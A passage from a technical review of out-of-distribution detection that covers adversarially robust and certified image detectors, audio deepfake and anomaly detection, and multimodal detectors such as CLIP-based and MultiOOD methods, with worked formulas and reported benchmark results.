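Stoica and colleagues designed ROSS to resist attacks in either direction. It adds random noise to the input 25 times and computes an ordinary score, such as GEN, for each copy. It then uses the median $m$ of the 25 scores instead of a single score, because a few extreme values can't move a median far. It measures instability with the median absolute deviation $d$, the typical distance of the scores from $m$. OOD images tend to have less stable scores.

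Stability alone isn't enough, since some far-OOD images have scores that are stable and low. ROSS therefore rewards stability only above a gate $g$, set so that 95% of held-out ID images have a median above it:

$$s_{\text{ROSS}}(x) = \min(m, g) + \max(0,\, m-g)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{d}\right)$$

With $g = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, an image with a median of 0.9 gets 1.4 if $d$ is 0.01 and 1.0 if $d$ is 0.05. An image with a median of 0.6 gets 0.6 however stable its scores are.

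A system with its threshold at $g$ accepts the same images as it would with the median alone, because the bonus only raises scores that are already above $g$. The instability measure affects the AUROC by changing the ranking among accepted images. With GEN on CIFAR-10, AUROC was 83.7% for the median and 84.7% for ROSS. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet the two were practically equal, so the smoothing probably accounts for most of ROSS's performance.

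Smoothing has a price, which depends on the standard deviation of the noise. The table gives AUROCs for ROSS with GEN on CIFAR-10:

| Noise | No attack | OOD attacked, 4/255 | OOD attacked, 8/255 | ID attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 55.7% | 18.9% | 44.8% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 66.7% | 43.9% | 54.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 71.6% | 54.3% | 56.9% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 57.2% | 50.5% | 55.8% |

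With noise of 0.025, detection stays good on unaltered images but fails under a strong attack. Stoica and colleagues chose 0.1, which lowers performance on unaltered images by more than six points. At that setting, AUROC under attack is 54.3%, far above the 3.5% for GEN without ROSS but close to chance, and FPR95 is 88%. With noise of 0.25, the attack does little further damage because detection is already weak without it. ROSS works better against small changes, with an AUROC of 78.8% when combined with GEN at 2/255, for attacks on either side.

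The extra computation is modest because the 25 copies can go through the network together. On one graphics card, the time per image rose from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds.

### An attack aimed at ROSS

The attacks in these tables follow the gradient of the base score, GEN, not ROSS. Stoica and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that averages gradients over random draws of the noise, and they report results for five noisy copies and a budget of 4/255. It was weaker than the attack on the base score, leaving AUROC about 3 points higher and FPR95 about 7 points lower. They argue that the base score gives a precise direction, while gradients averaged over noise vary a lot, and they cite earlier work where averaging helped only with much larger noise.

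This plausibly explains why the attack did badly, but it isn't evidence that ROSS is hard to attack. Someone who knows the whole detector can still use the simpler attack, so full knowledge can't make the best attack weaker. If the adaptive attack does worse, its search has missed images that the simpler attack found.

The formula suggests reasons for this. The gradient of a median of five scores comes from a single noisy copy, and which copy that is can change at every step. The term $\lambda/d$ can also jump when $d$ is small. An attacker who only wants an outlier accepted can ignore the bonus and raise the average base score over many noisy copies, starting from the image that the simpler attack produced. Until someone tries such attacks, 54.3% is best read as an upper bound. Stoica and colleagues also found that black-box attacks couldn't reliably lower the ROSS score within a budget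 of 8/255, but black-box attacks are usually weaker than those that use gradients.

### Certificates from interval bounds

A certificate is calculated for every input in the attack budget at once, so it doesn't depend on searching for a bad input. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) introduced GOOD, a method that applies this approach to OOD detection. GOOD uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel value with the range of values an attacker could give it and propagates these ranges through the network layer by layer.

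Take a tiny network with inputs $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.6$ and a budget of 0.1. Its output is the sum of two ReLU units:

$$z = \max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2) + \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1)$$

The inputs lie in [0.4, 0.6] and [0.5, 0.7], so the first unit lies in [0.1, 0.7] and the second in [0, 0.3]. The output therefore can't exceed 1.0, whatever the attacker does. The true maximum is 0.7. The bound is higher because it combines the largest values of both units, which no single input can produce together. In a deep network this overestimate grows from layer to layer, and for an ordinary network the final bound is usually too loose to be useful.

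During training, GOOD computes an upper bound on the network's confidence across the whole perturbation budget around each training outlier, and trains the network to lower that bound. After training, the same calculation gives a certified bound for any new image. If the bound for an image of a mailbox is below the detection threshold, no change within the budget can get the image accepted as in-distribution.

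The certificate limits how far an attacker can raise the confidence of an OOD image, but it doesn't protect against someone altering a stop sign so that the detector rejects it. Each image has its own bound, and for some OOD images, especially near-OOD ones, the bound is too high to be useful. The perturbation budget for CIFAR-10 was 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels, much less than the 8/255 in the tables above. The certificate gives no guarantee for larger changes, such as those in Borji's heavily altered images.

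GOOD has to keep the entire classifier easy to bound, and this limits its accuracy. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2022) avoid this in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*. Their method, ProoD, certifies only a small discriminator that estimates the probability $q(x)$ that an input is ID, and combines it with an ordinary classifier for $K$ classes:

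$$p_k(x) = q(x)\,p_k^{\text{cls}}(x) + \frac{1-q(x)}{K}$$

Suppose interval bounds prove that $q$ stays below 0.2 for every permitted perturbation of a mailbox image. With ten classes, the top probability then stays below $0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28$, even if the attacker fully controls the classifier's output. Since the classifier needs no bounds, it can be as large and accurate as any other, and detection without an attack stays close to that of outlier exposure. But the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the small discriminator. If it can't tell a fox from a dog, $q$ is high for the fox and the certificate is useless for that image. A change to the discriminator's architecture also keeps confidence low far from the training data, where Hein and colleagues proved that ordinary ReLU networks become overconfident.

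### Certificates from smoothing

Smoothing can also give a certificate, without bounds on individual layers. Suppose a detector's score is the median of a base score under Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If an attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance of at most $r$, the new median lies between two percentiles of the scores around the original image:

$$\Phi(-r/\sigma) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi(r/\sigma)$$

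where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $r = \sigma$ these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. The result holds for any network, however irregular, because moving the centre of the noise by a small distance hardly changes which images the noise produces.

ROSS also uses a smoothed median, but this bound guarantees it little protection. A change of 8/255 in each of 3,072 pixel values has a length of 1.74, which is more than 17 times the noise's standard deviation of 0.1, so the upper percentile is indistinguishable from 100. Even a change of 1/255 allows the median to rise to the 98.5th percentile, which 25 noisy copies are too few to estimate. Larger noise would tighten the bound but, as the table for ROSS shows, it would ruin ordinary detection.

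Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) reduce this problem in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which introduced DISTRO. A diffusion model removes most of the added noise before classification, so the classifier receives something close to a normal image. The smoothing certificate covers changes of limited Euclidean length and needs no special architecture. But it requires many noisy copies of each image, and because it relies on sampling, it holds with high probability, not certainty.

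### Gradient masking

Most defences have no certificate, so the evidence for their robustness is only as strong as the attacks used to test them. Defences are most often overrated because of gradient masking, in which missing, random or misleading gradients cause gradient-based attacks to fail even though adversarial examples still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. They used the gradient of a smooth approximation when a step such as rounding had no useful gradient, and averaged gradients over many draws when the defence was random.

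They also list warning signs: more steps or a larger budget don't make an attack stronger, iterative attacks don't beat single-step ones, or an attacker with the network's parameters does worse than one without. SaGD's improvement under PGD and the weak adaptive attack on ROSS should both be checked for these signs. HALO did better on such checks, as its AUROC changed by less than 0.1 points between 40 and 120 steps and two black-box attacks were less effective than PGD. This makes gradient masking less likely, though an attack with a better objective could still succeed.

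Testing a defence with an adaptive attack does not guarantee that it is robust. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences whose designers had already attempted adaptive evaluations. Many of the earlier attacks were complicated, with several loss terms that worked against each other, or targeted one component of the defence and ignored another. Their own attacks were mostly simpler, but they designed each one for the particular defence, and no standard set of attacks would have replaced that work.

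A credible test of a robust detector should therefore report:

- the budget, what the attacker knows, and separate results for attacks on ID images, on OOD images and on both;
- an attack on the final score, with all preprocessing and randomness included, alongside attacks on simpler parts of the detector, counting the worst result for each image;
- results for more steps, more restarts and larger budgets, up to one so large that the attacker could copy an ordinary ID image, where AUROC should be 50% or lower;
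- a black-box attack, and the same attack on an undefended detector, which should collapse;
- AUROC and classification accuracy on unaltered images, and the share of attacked images that pass a threshold set on unaltered ID images;
- the code and trained weights, so that other people can try to break it.

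## Audio: unseen voices, synthesisers and channels

Much of the research on unfamiliar audio concerns fake speech. A deepfake detector classifies speech as "genuine" or "fake", and its designers want it to recognise fakes from synthesisers that did not exist when they trained it. Audio papers often call this an OOD problem, but the goal is to label the recording correctly, which is different from flagging it as unfamiliar.

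When genuine speech passes through a new telephone codec, a method of compressing speech for transmission, the recording differs from the training data. An OOD detector should therefore reject it, but a deepfake detector should label it "genuine" because a person really spoke.

| Recording | Deepfake detector | OOD detector |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, familiar codec | Genuine | Accept |
| Genuine, new codec | Genuine | Reject |
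| Fake, synthesiser in the training data | Fake | Accept |
| Fake, new synthesiser | Fake | Reject |

A bank that treated every unfamiliar recording as fake would turn away customers who had merely changed networks.

*Neural Codec Source Tracing* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to sort recordings into genuine speech and the output of six neural codecs, which many speech generators use to produce their sound. On new recordings from the same sources, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed and false labels, was 99.99%. MSP separated these classes from other kinds of fakes with an average AUROC of 97.5% and an FPR95 of 9.7%. The energy score did about as well, but AUROC was lower for nearest neighbours (95.0%) and the Mahalanobis score (89.9%).

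On genuine speech from three new sources, however, the F1 scores were 16.9%, 77.0% and 4.8%. Xie and colleagues found that the network was extremely confident about inputs like its training data and less confident about everything else, genuine or fake. Low confidence was therefore good evidence that a recording was unfamiliar, but not that it was fake. The AUROC of 97.5% doesn't reflect this problem because all the OOD recordings in that test were fake.

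### Equal error rate and four meanings of "unseen"

Audio researchers mostly report the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold for the label "genuine" where the share of fakes accepted equals the share of genuine recordings rejected. Raising the threshold lets fewer fakes through but rejects more genuine speech. An EER of 0% is perfect, 50% is no better than guessing, and a value above 50% means the detector tends to rank fakes above genuine speech. Finding the EER threshold requires the labels of the test recordings, so a deployed system with a fixed threshold may do worse.

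A low EER on "unseen" data can mean several things. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoReLoop*, distinguish four of them and compared 14 test sets with their own detector's training data. The table gives examples, with the EERs of the detector before they modified it:

| What is new | Example | EER |
|---|---|---|
| Only the utterance | DFADD, whose five synthesisers all occur in the training data | 0.00% |
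| The generator, meaning the particular synthesis system | ASVspoof 2019, with 13 new attacks, mostly of familiar types | 0.34% |
| The family, meaning the broader type of synthesis | No test set clearly qualifies as a whole | |
| The domain, meaning the dataset, channel or recording conditions | ASVspoof 2021 LA, with the same 13 attacks over new channels | 2.73% |

The perfect result on DFADD shows only that the detector recognises new sentences from synthesisers used in its training data. The two ASVspoof sets share their attacks, so the eightfold rise in EER between them probably comes mostly from the channel. The published information on several other test sets doesn't identify the generators, and Feng and colleagues record their novelty as unknown.

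The 14 EERs average 2.86%, but each uses its own ideal threshold. With a single threshold for all the recordings, the EER is 4.85%. CoReLoop lowers this to 3.74% by passing each recording through part of the network a second time, with small added modules that adapt the network to its own output. Because of the overlap with the training data, Feng and colleagues describe this as an improvement on varied new data, not on unseen generators in general.

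### New synthesisers and new speakers

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger failure in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*. They trained a detector on Mandarin speech from three voice-cloning systems, using a speech model pretrained on 436,000 hours of recordings. Its EER was 0.83% on new speakers with the same three systems, but 24.84% on eight newer synthesisers.

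That test had only 157 genuine and 169 fake clips, so the EER corresponds to about 39 misclassified genuine clips and 42 misclassified fakes. Sampling uncertainty is roughly seven points either way, far too little to explain the rise. But most of the fakes came from closed systems or demonstration pages, and their recording conditions may have differed too. The same detector had EERs of only 3.48% and 4.59% on two English test sets from 2021, which also contain synthesisers absent from its training data. New synthesisers are therefore not always hard to detect, and the older systems in those sets probably leave more obvious traces.

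Noise can harm detection almost as much as a new synthesiser. With background noise 10 decibels below the speech, the EER rose from 0.83% to 16.24%, and training on noisy recordings brought it down to 2.55%. Hong and colleagues also tested a speaker-verification system, which checks whether a voice belongs to the claimed person. At a threshold where it accepted 0.01% of ordinary impostors, it accepted 43% to 83% of cloned recordings, depending on the cloning system. A good clone closely resembles the claimed person's voice, so a check for unfamiliar voices can't be expected to catch it.

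Hong, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *TWINSHIFT*, varied the speaker and the synthesiser separately. They trained four detectors on fakes from one synthesiser and tested them on that synthesiser and another. These are the average EERs:

| Synthesiser | Same speakers | New speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 1.0% | 5.2% |
| New | 39.6% | 54.8% |

Changing the synthesiser did far more harm than changing the speakers, and changing both made the detectors slightly worse than guessing.

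The full TWINSHIFT benchmark has six environments, each pairing a synthesiser with its own set of genuine speech. How well a detector transfers between two environments depends on which one it was trained on. The detector RawNet2 had an equal error rate (EER) of 11% when trained on HierSpeech++ and tested on MeloTTS, but 42% the other way round. Hong and colleagues suggest that some synthesisers leave consistent traces that help a detector recognise speech from others, while detectors trained on the most natural synthesisers learn subtle cues that apply to no others.

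The genuine speech may matter as much. Three of the environments draw it from the same two collections, though with different speakers, and transfer among those three gave EERs between 0.05% and 17%, compared with 7% to 98% for all other transfers. Detectors trained on OZSpeech, one of the most natural synthesisers, had EERs above 94% on MeloTTS whatever their architecture. Guessing would give about 50%, so these detectors do separate genuine from fake recordings but label them the wrong way round. This could happen if they had learned the recording quality of their genuine speech instead of signs of synthesis.

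### Which layers generalise

Pretrained speech models learn from large amounts of unlabelled audio, and a deepfake detector can use features from any of their layers. *Improving Out-of-Domain Audio Deepfake Detection via Layer Selection and Fusion* (Serrano, Duroselle and colleagues, 2025) trained a small classifier on each layer of six such models in turn, leaving the models' weights unchanged. The training data contained eight attacks, and the tests used other attacks, languages and recordings from social networks.

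In all six models the EER was high in the earliest layers, fell sharply towards the middle and rose again near the output, plausibly because the last layers specialise in the pretraining task and discard details of how the sound was made. The best layer was the sixth of 12 in BEATs and the fourth of 12 in WavLM Base. Stopping at the best layer also saves computation and reduces the detector's parameters by up to 80%. Serrano and colleagues chose these layers by their results on the test sets, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

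No model was best on every test set. BEATs had an EER of 4.1% on multilingual synthetic speech but 42.0% on the social-network recordings, where a larger version of WavLM had 5.4%. Combining the scores of four models gave more even results, with EERs of 5.8% on the multilingual speech and 6.4% on the social-network recordings.

### Detectors that estimate their own uncertainty

Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *FADEL*, replace softmax with a method that keeps track of how much evidence the network has. For each of $K$ classes, the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$. The class probabilities and the uncertainty $u$ are then

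$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\sum_j \alpha_j}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{\sum_j \alpha_j}$$

With no evidence for either "genuine" or "fake", both probabilities are 50% and $u$ is 1. With evidence of 49 for each, the probabilities are still 50%, but $u$ is 0.02 because the network has plenty of evidence, even though it conflicts. Evidence of 98 for "genuine" and none for "fake" gives a 99% probability of "genuine" and the same $u$ of 0.02. A single network can therefore distinguish ambiguity from ignorance, as an ensemble does through disagreement among its members.

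FADEL lowered the average equal error rate of the AASIST detector from 1.47% to 1.21% on the 13 new attacks of ASVspoof 2019, and from 8.08% to 5.60% on the 2021 recordings. Average uncertainty was higher for the attacks that caused more errors, with three exceptions among the 13.

These results concern labels, and Kang and colleagues did not measure how well $u$ separates familiar from unfamiliar recordings. Their training loss covers only genuine speech and known fakes, so it does not force the evidence to be low for other recordings. Even a perfect $u$ would be high for both a new synthesiser and a new telephone codec, and someone would still have to find out which was the cause.

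### Tracing the synthesiser

Investigators often want to know which system produced a fake recording. Source tracing treats this as classification, with one class per synthesiser. In its open-set form, the classifier must also reject audio from synthesisers absent from its training data, which is ordinary OOD detection.

*Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks* (Negroni, Bestagini and Tubaro, 2026) uses a network that compares parts of a spectrogram, a picture of a sound's frequencies over time, with stored parts of training recordings. The closest matches determine the class, so an investigator can inspect the examples behind a decision. The network identified 44 known synthesiser families with 99.7% accuracy. A version trained to distinguish 54 individual systems, some of which differed only in size or training data, reached 88.1%.

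*Anchoring the Unknown* (2026) cites an earlier tracer that rejects unknown synthesisers using a variant of the energy score, with an FPR95 of 8.3%. It also notes that open-set studies have typically held out only a few systems, which makes such figures hard to compare. *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* (2025) describes source verification, an alternative that compares a recording with reference recordings from a suspected source. New references can be added without retraining on every possible generator.

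Negroni and colleagues also found that the network, when trained on English, averaged only 60.5% accuracy across 38 other languages. Excluding four families whose English training examples all had the same speaker raised this to 89.1%. The network had probably learned to associate that speaker's voice with the synthesiser. For 38 of the 44 families, the most important stored example lay above 3,000 Hz. A traditional telephone line carries almost nothing above 3,400 Hz, so a call could remove much of the evidence.

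### Keywords, sound events and machines

The same two goals appear outside fake-speech detection. Keyword spotters detect a few words such as "yes" or "stop". An "unknown" class covers other words and works like the extra class for outliers in image classifiers. *PatchDSU* (2025) tests keyword spotters on the same keywords cut from audiobooks and recorded talks, where the correct response is still the keyword. *Ensemble Confidence Calibration for Sound Event Detection in Open-environment* (2025) likewise uses "out of domain" for familiar events recorded in new surroundings, which a system should still label correctly.

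Results for detecting unfamiliar sounds are modest. *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that a training method developed for images lowered FPR95 from 77.0% to 69.2% and raised AUROC from 69.7% to 73.5% on Kinetics-Sound, a dataset of sounds from videos.

Detection is easier when the unfamiliar sound comes from a different kind of machine. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on seven machines and used eight others as OOD data. FPR95 was 36.4% with MSP and 22.4% with the paper's own score, which summarises each recording differently. A common approach is to average the features of all the segments in a recording, but this can hide an anomaly. Suppose a normal recording has one segment with features (1, 1) and another with (−1, −1), while an abnormal one has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both average to (0, 0), though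 no segment of one resembles a segment of the other. AP-OOD instead learns several weighted averages, each giving more weight to a particular kind of segment.

Finding a fault in a known type of machine is harder. DCASE, a series of public challenges in sound analysis, runs a yearly task in which the training data contain only normal sounds. Each machine comes with 990 clips from its usual condition and only 10 from a changed one, such as a different speed or load (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026, *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2*). A system must use the same threshold for both conditions. In 2026 it also received sound from a second, more distant microphone to help it recognise background noise.

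For a toy car, the baseline system had an AUROC of 75.6% when the normal clips came from the usual condition and 37.9% when they came from the changed one. The second figure is below 50% because the system tended to rate a healthy car in the changed condition as more abnormal than a faulty one, even though the change, like the new telephone codec, was harmless.

The official score combines AUROC with a version restricted to low false-alarm rates, and random guessing scores about 50%. In the DCASE (2026) results, the winner scored 70.2% and the baseline 59.8%. Thresholds remain a problem even for the winner. It detected all the faults in a dust collector, but only 61% of its alarms for that machine were correct, and it detected just 47% of the faults in a toy drone.

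### What changes for an attacker

Four seconds of speech at 16,000 samples per second contain 64,000 values, about 21 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. An attacker can therefore make small changes to many more values, but as with images, this does not necessarily make the attack easier.

The bigger difference is what happens to the sound on its way to the detector. An attacker who uploads a file controls every sample, unless the service compresses it. Lossy compression removes detail that listeners are unlikely to notice, which may include the attacker's change. An attacker who plays the sound through a loudspeaker has less control. If $x$ is the speech and $\delta$ the change, the microphone receives roughly

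$$y = h * (x + \delta) + n$$

where $n$ is background noise, $h$ describes the loudspeaker and the room, and the star stands for convolution, which here adds many delayed and weakened copies of the sound. The room alters $\delta$ along with the speech, and a change computed for one room may fail in another. The attacker can look for a change that works on average over many simulated rooms, much as the maker of a roadside sign has to allow for different angles and light. Simulating them is routine. For five of its machines, DCASE measured how sound travels from the machine and the loudspeakers to the microphones, and used convolution to create the recordings.

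Neither compression nor a room is a reliable defence, since both also change ordinary speech and can push it away from the training data.

Image attacks usually limit the largest change to any pixel value, and a similar limit on samples says little about what people hear. Suppose speech has a typical amplitude of 0.05 and the attacker's change has one of 0.002. The difference in level is

$$20\log_{10}\frac{0.05}{0.002} \approx 28 \text{ decibels}$$

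Loud speech may mask a change that is 28 decibels quieter and at similar frequencies. In a pause where the background has an amplitude of 0.0005, the same change is 12 decibels louder than the background, and listeners may hear it as a hiss.

A large change to a waveform can also be inaudible. Delaying a steady 1,000 Hz tone by half a millisecond turns every peak into a trough, but the tone sounds the same. The difference between the two waveforms has twice the amplitude of the tone, so it is 6 decibels louder than the tone. A certificate that covered small changes to each sample would therefore not cover a short delay, a slight change of speed or an echo.

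### How audio detectors fare under attack

Ordinary sound editing is often enough to cause errors in deepfake speech detectors. *DeePen* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2025) applied 17 kinds of modification, such as added noise, echo and compression, to genuine and fake speech, without access to the detectors' parameters. Every academic and commercial detector tested had weaknesses, though some resisted most of the modifications. Detectors mistook fake speech for genuine and genuine speech for fake. Adding background music reduced one academic detector's accuracy on genuine speech from 99% to 22%, because the detector treated the music as a sign of fakery. Retraining on the modifications helped against some of them, and sometimes against others not used in the retraining, but several still caused errors.

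Some of these modifications are audible, so a person might notice what the detector missed. *Proteus* (2026) automates the search for combinations of modifications and discards those that make speech too hard to understand or change the speaker's identity too much. It also cites studies in which codecs caused the largest drops in performance and realistic communication conditions, which can occur without an attack, raised EERs by 12% to 18%.

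Attacks that use gradients do more damage. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) compared detectors that read the raw waveform with detectors that read spectrograms, and found that distortions listeners may not notice could fool the detectors. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes adaptive attacks with full access to both a speaker-verification system and a deepfake detector. One of them raised the EER by 27 to 51 points while the altered speech still passed as the target speaker. As with image classifiers that have detectors attached, one attack could fool both the main system and the detector.

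The test data of ASVspoof 5, a recent edition of the challenge, include adversarial attacks. But the recordings are fixed, so the attacks are not tailored to detectors built later. A good result on this data is evidence of robustness only to oblivious attackers.

All these attacks target the label "genuine" or "fake", or the speaker's identity. Xie and colleagues and Hofmann and colleagues applied softmax, energy and distance scores to audio, but neither group let an attacker alter the recordings to change those scores. This gap matters less for MSP, since a confident wrong label is enough to pass it. For the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores, the expectation that an adaptive attacker would succeed is extrapolated from images. That extrapolation is reasonable if the attacker has the model's parameters and can submit a file directly, because these scores have usable gradients in audio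 networks too. Experiments on images can't show whether such an attack would still work after passing through a telephone codec or being played in a room, or whether people would hear it.

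## Several modalities: images with text, and video with sound

A video clip gives a detector two streams of data, the pictures and the sound, and either can be unfamiliar without the other. Suppose a classifier was trained on clips of barking dogs and meowing cats. A screaming fox is new in both streams. A dog filmed with a jackhammer running off camera is new only in its sound. A dog that meows is new only in the combination, because the training data contain many dog pictures and many meows but never the two together.

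If half the training clips show barking dogs and the other half show meowing cats, dogs and meows each appear in half the clips, but never together. For a clip that pairs a dog with a meow, $p(x_v)$ and $p(x_a)$ are therefore both high for the video $x_v$ and the audio $x_a$, while $p(x_v, x_a)$ is zero. Two detectors that each score one stream will accept this clip at any sensible threshold, and only a score computed from both streams can reject it. Whether a detector should reject it depends on the task. An app that labels home videos can accept the clip, since a cat may be off screen, but a bank that checks a customer's face and voice together should be suspicious if they belong to different people.

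Most detectors that combine images with text use the text as a list of classes to accept, not as part of the input.

### Detection with a list of names

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. Training moved each picture's vector towards the vector of its caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a picture, a system uses one sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the class whose sentence vector has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's vector. This method needs no training images of the classes.

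Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, trace this line of detectors to Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), which is MSP applied to the similarities. If $c_k$ is the picture's similarity to the sentence for class $k$, and $T$ is a temperature, then

$$s(x) = \frac{e^{c_{\max}/T}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{c_k/T}}$$

Cosine similarities usually differ by only a few tenths, so at $T = 1$ the score is close to $(1 + c_{\max} - \bar c)/K$, where $\bar c$ is the average similarity. The score therefore ranks images by how much the best-matching name's similarity exceeds the average. In the experiments, results were steady at temperatures of about 0.1 or higher.

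MCM has the same blind spot as MSP, because subtracting 0.1 from every similarity leaves the score unchanged. Negative labels, which are names of things outside the ID classes, reduce this problem. They enter the sum in the denominator but can never supply the numerator. The table shows invented similarities for two pictures, with dog, cat and truck as the ID classes, mushroom and lighthouse as negative labels, and $T = 0.1$:

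| Picture | Dog | Cat | Truck | Mushroom | Lighthouse | MCM | With negative labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Lighthouse | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.21 |

Like outlier exposure, negative labels require a guess about what the outliers will be, although names are much easier to collect than pictures. Some methods have a model propose names for unknown classes. Lee and colleagues used as many negative sentences as class names, some as vague as "an unrelated object". Few-shot methods instead learn the prompts from a handful of labelled images. They replace the words around the class name with adjustable numbers and tune those, while CLIP's weights stay fixed.

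A badly chosen negative label harms detection. When the ID classes were breeds of pet, adding "a photo of a pet" to the negative sentences made detection considerably worse, as expected, since that sentence also describes every ID image. The same happened with food, birds and dog breeds.

### What "in-distribution" means after training on the web

Defining ID data by the training distribution is of little use for CLIP, because its training pictures probably included lighthouses, foxes and airplanes, and cartoons of all three. A picture of a lighthouse is OOD only because an engineer left "lighthouse" off the list of class names. Adding the word makes the same picture in-distribution without any change to the network.

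The detector therefore checks whether a picture shows something on the list, which is closer to classification than to detecting novelty. CLIP has already learned features for many of the classes treated as unknown, which partly addresses Li and colleagues' objection that a classifier never learns the features of unknown classes. But, as with classifiers pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the benefit may not extend to objects missing from the pretraining data, such as a newly designed machine part.

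Testing on pictures published after the model ensures that the model has not memorised them. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this for CLIP in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, using StreetSurfaceVis, a dataset of road surfaces. CLIP could still have seen many other pictures of asphalt in training.

A list of class names also doesn't specify how the images should look. "Dog" covers a photograph, a cartoon and an X-ray of a dog. A hospital that wants to reject images from an unfamiliar scanner can't do this by listing organs, so it needs in-distribution images.

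### Strengths, and sensitivity to wording

With the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the class list, Lee and colleagues report an average AUROC of 92.6% and FPR95 of 32.9% for CLIP ViT-B/16 with negative sentences. The best ImageNet-trained classifier in their comparison, a ResNet-50 with the maximum logit, had an AUROC of about 88% and an FPR95 of 52.6%. CLIP's advantage in AUROC was large on Places scenes (93.2% against 84.1%) but very small on textures (88.5% against 87.6%).

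They credit the language, which lets the detector compare a picture with concepts as well as with other pictures. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of scale, because CLIP also trained on far more images than the ImageNet classifiers did. Pretraining matters a great deal in their results. ALIGN, a similar model from Google, had an AUROC of 99.0% on iNaturalist but only 82.1% on textures. All four OOD datasets are also fairly easy, and later CLIP detectors still do much worse on near-OOD data such as NINCO.

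Ordinary image noise and blur hardly affected detection, except for high levels of salt-and-pepper noise. Changes in wording had a larger effect. When Lee and colleagues rephrased the ID sentences with synonyms and different structures, AUROC tended to fall as the new sentences moved away from the originals in CLIP's text space. The correlation was about −0.42, so distance explains only about 18% of the variation in AUROC, and an engineer can't use it to predict which phrasing will fail.

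They go further and call the text side vulnerable to perturbation, but their evidence for this is weaker. It comes from varying the length and vocabulary of the negative sentences, which had different effects on different datasets. None of it comes from typing errors or attacks. In most systems the engineer writes the sentences and nobody outside can change them, so bad wording is a configuration mistake that validation data can catch. It becomes a security problem if users supply the class names themselves.

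### MultiOOD: actions in video, motion and sound

*MultiOOD* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first benchmark in which the inputs themselves have several streams. It combines five datasets of human actions (HMDB51, UCF101, Kinetics-600, EPIC-Kitchens and HAC), with more than 85,000 clips in total. The clips have video and optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves between frames, and some datasets also include audio. In the near-OOD tests, some classes of a dataset are ID and the rest are OOD. In the far-OOD tests, the OOD clips come from other datasets with no overlapping classes. Every OOD clip shows a new action, and its streams belong together, so the benchmark doesn't test mismatched streams such as a video of a dog with the sound of meowing.

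The network has an encoder and a classifier for each stream, and a joint classifier that reads all the features. Dong and colleagues noticed that the separate classifiers tend to agree on known actions and disagree on new ones. They measured the disagreement by adding up the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities, which gives 0 for identical predictions and 2 for completely different ones. On HMDB51, the average distance between video and optical flow was 0.63 for ID clips and 1.42 for OOD clips.

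Their training method, Agree-to-Disagree (A2D), tries to widen this gap using only ID clips. It trains both streams to give the correct class a high probability, but rewards them for spreading the remainder differently. For example, if both give "run" 80%, they get no reward when both put the other 20% on "kick", but they do when one puts it on "kick" and the other on "jump". The hope is that on a new action, where no class is correct, the streams will only disagree. A companion method, NP-Mix, makes synthetic outliers by blending the features of clips from neighbouring classes.

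With the energy score on near-OOD data, the two methods together reduced FPR95 from 22.5% to 6.5% on UCF101, from 43.4% to 36.4% on HMDB51 and from 68.8% to 63.7% on Kinetics-600. On Kinetics-600, the detector therefore still accepts nearly two thirds of the new actions.

### Disagreement as a score

A2D uses disagreement between the streams only in training and relies on ordinary scores afterwards. In *Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition*, Doorenbos, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested disagreement directly on Kinetics-600 and found it a weak signal, even in a network trained with A2D. Individual values can overlap even when the averages are as far apart as 0.63 and 1.42. The joint classifiers mislabel at least a fifth of the known Kinetics clips, so the streams probably often disagree about known actions, and they can also make the same wrong guess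 about a new one.

Their alternative is to check whether the streams combine in the usual way. On ID clips, a simple formula predicts the joint classifier's logit for each class $c$ from the logits of the separate classifiers:

$$\hat z_c = a_c\, z_c^{\text{video}} + b_c\, z_c^{\text{flow}} + w_c$$

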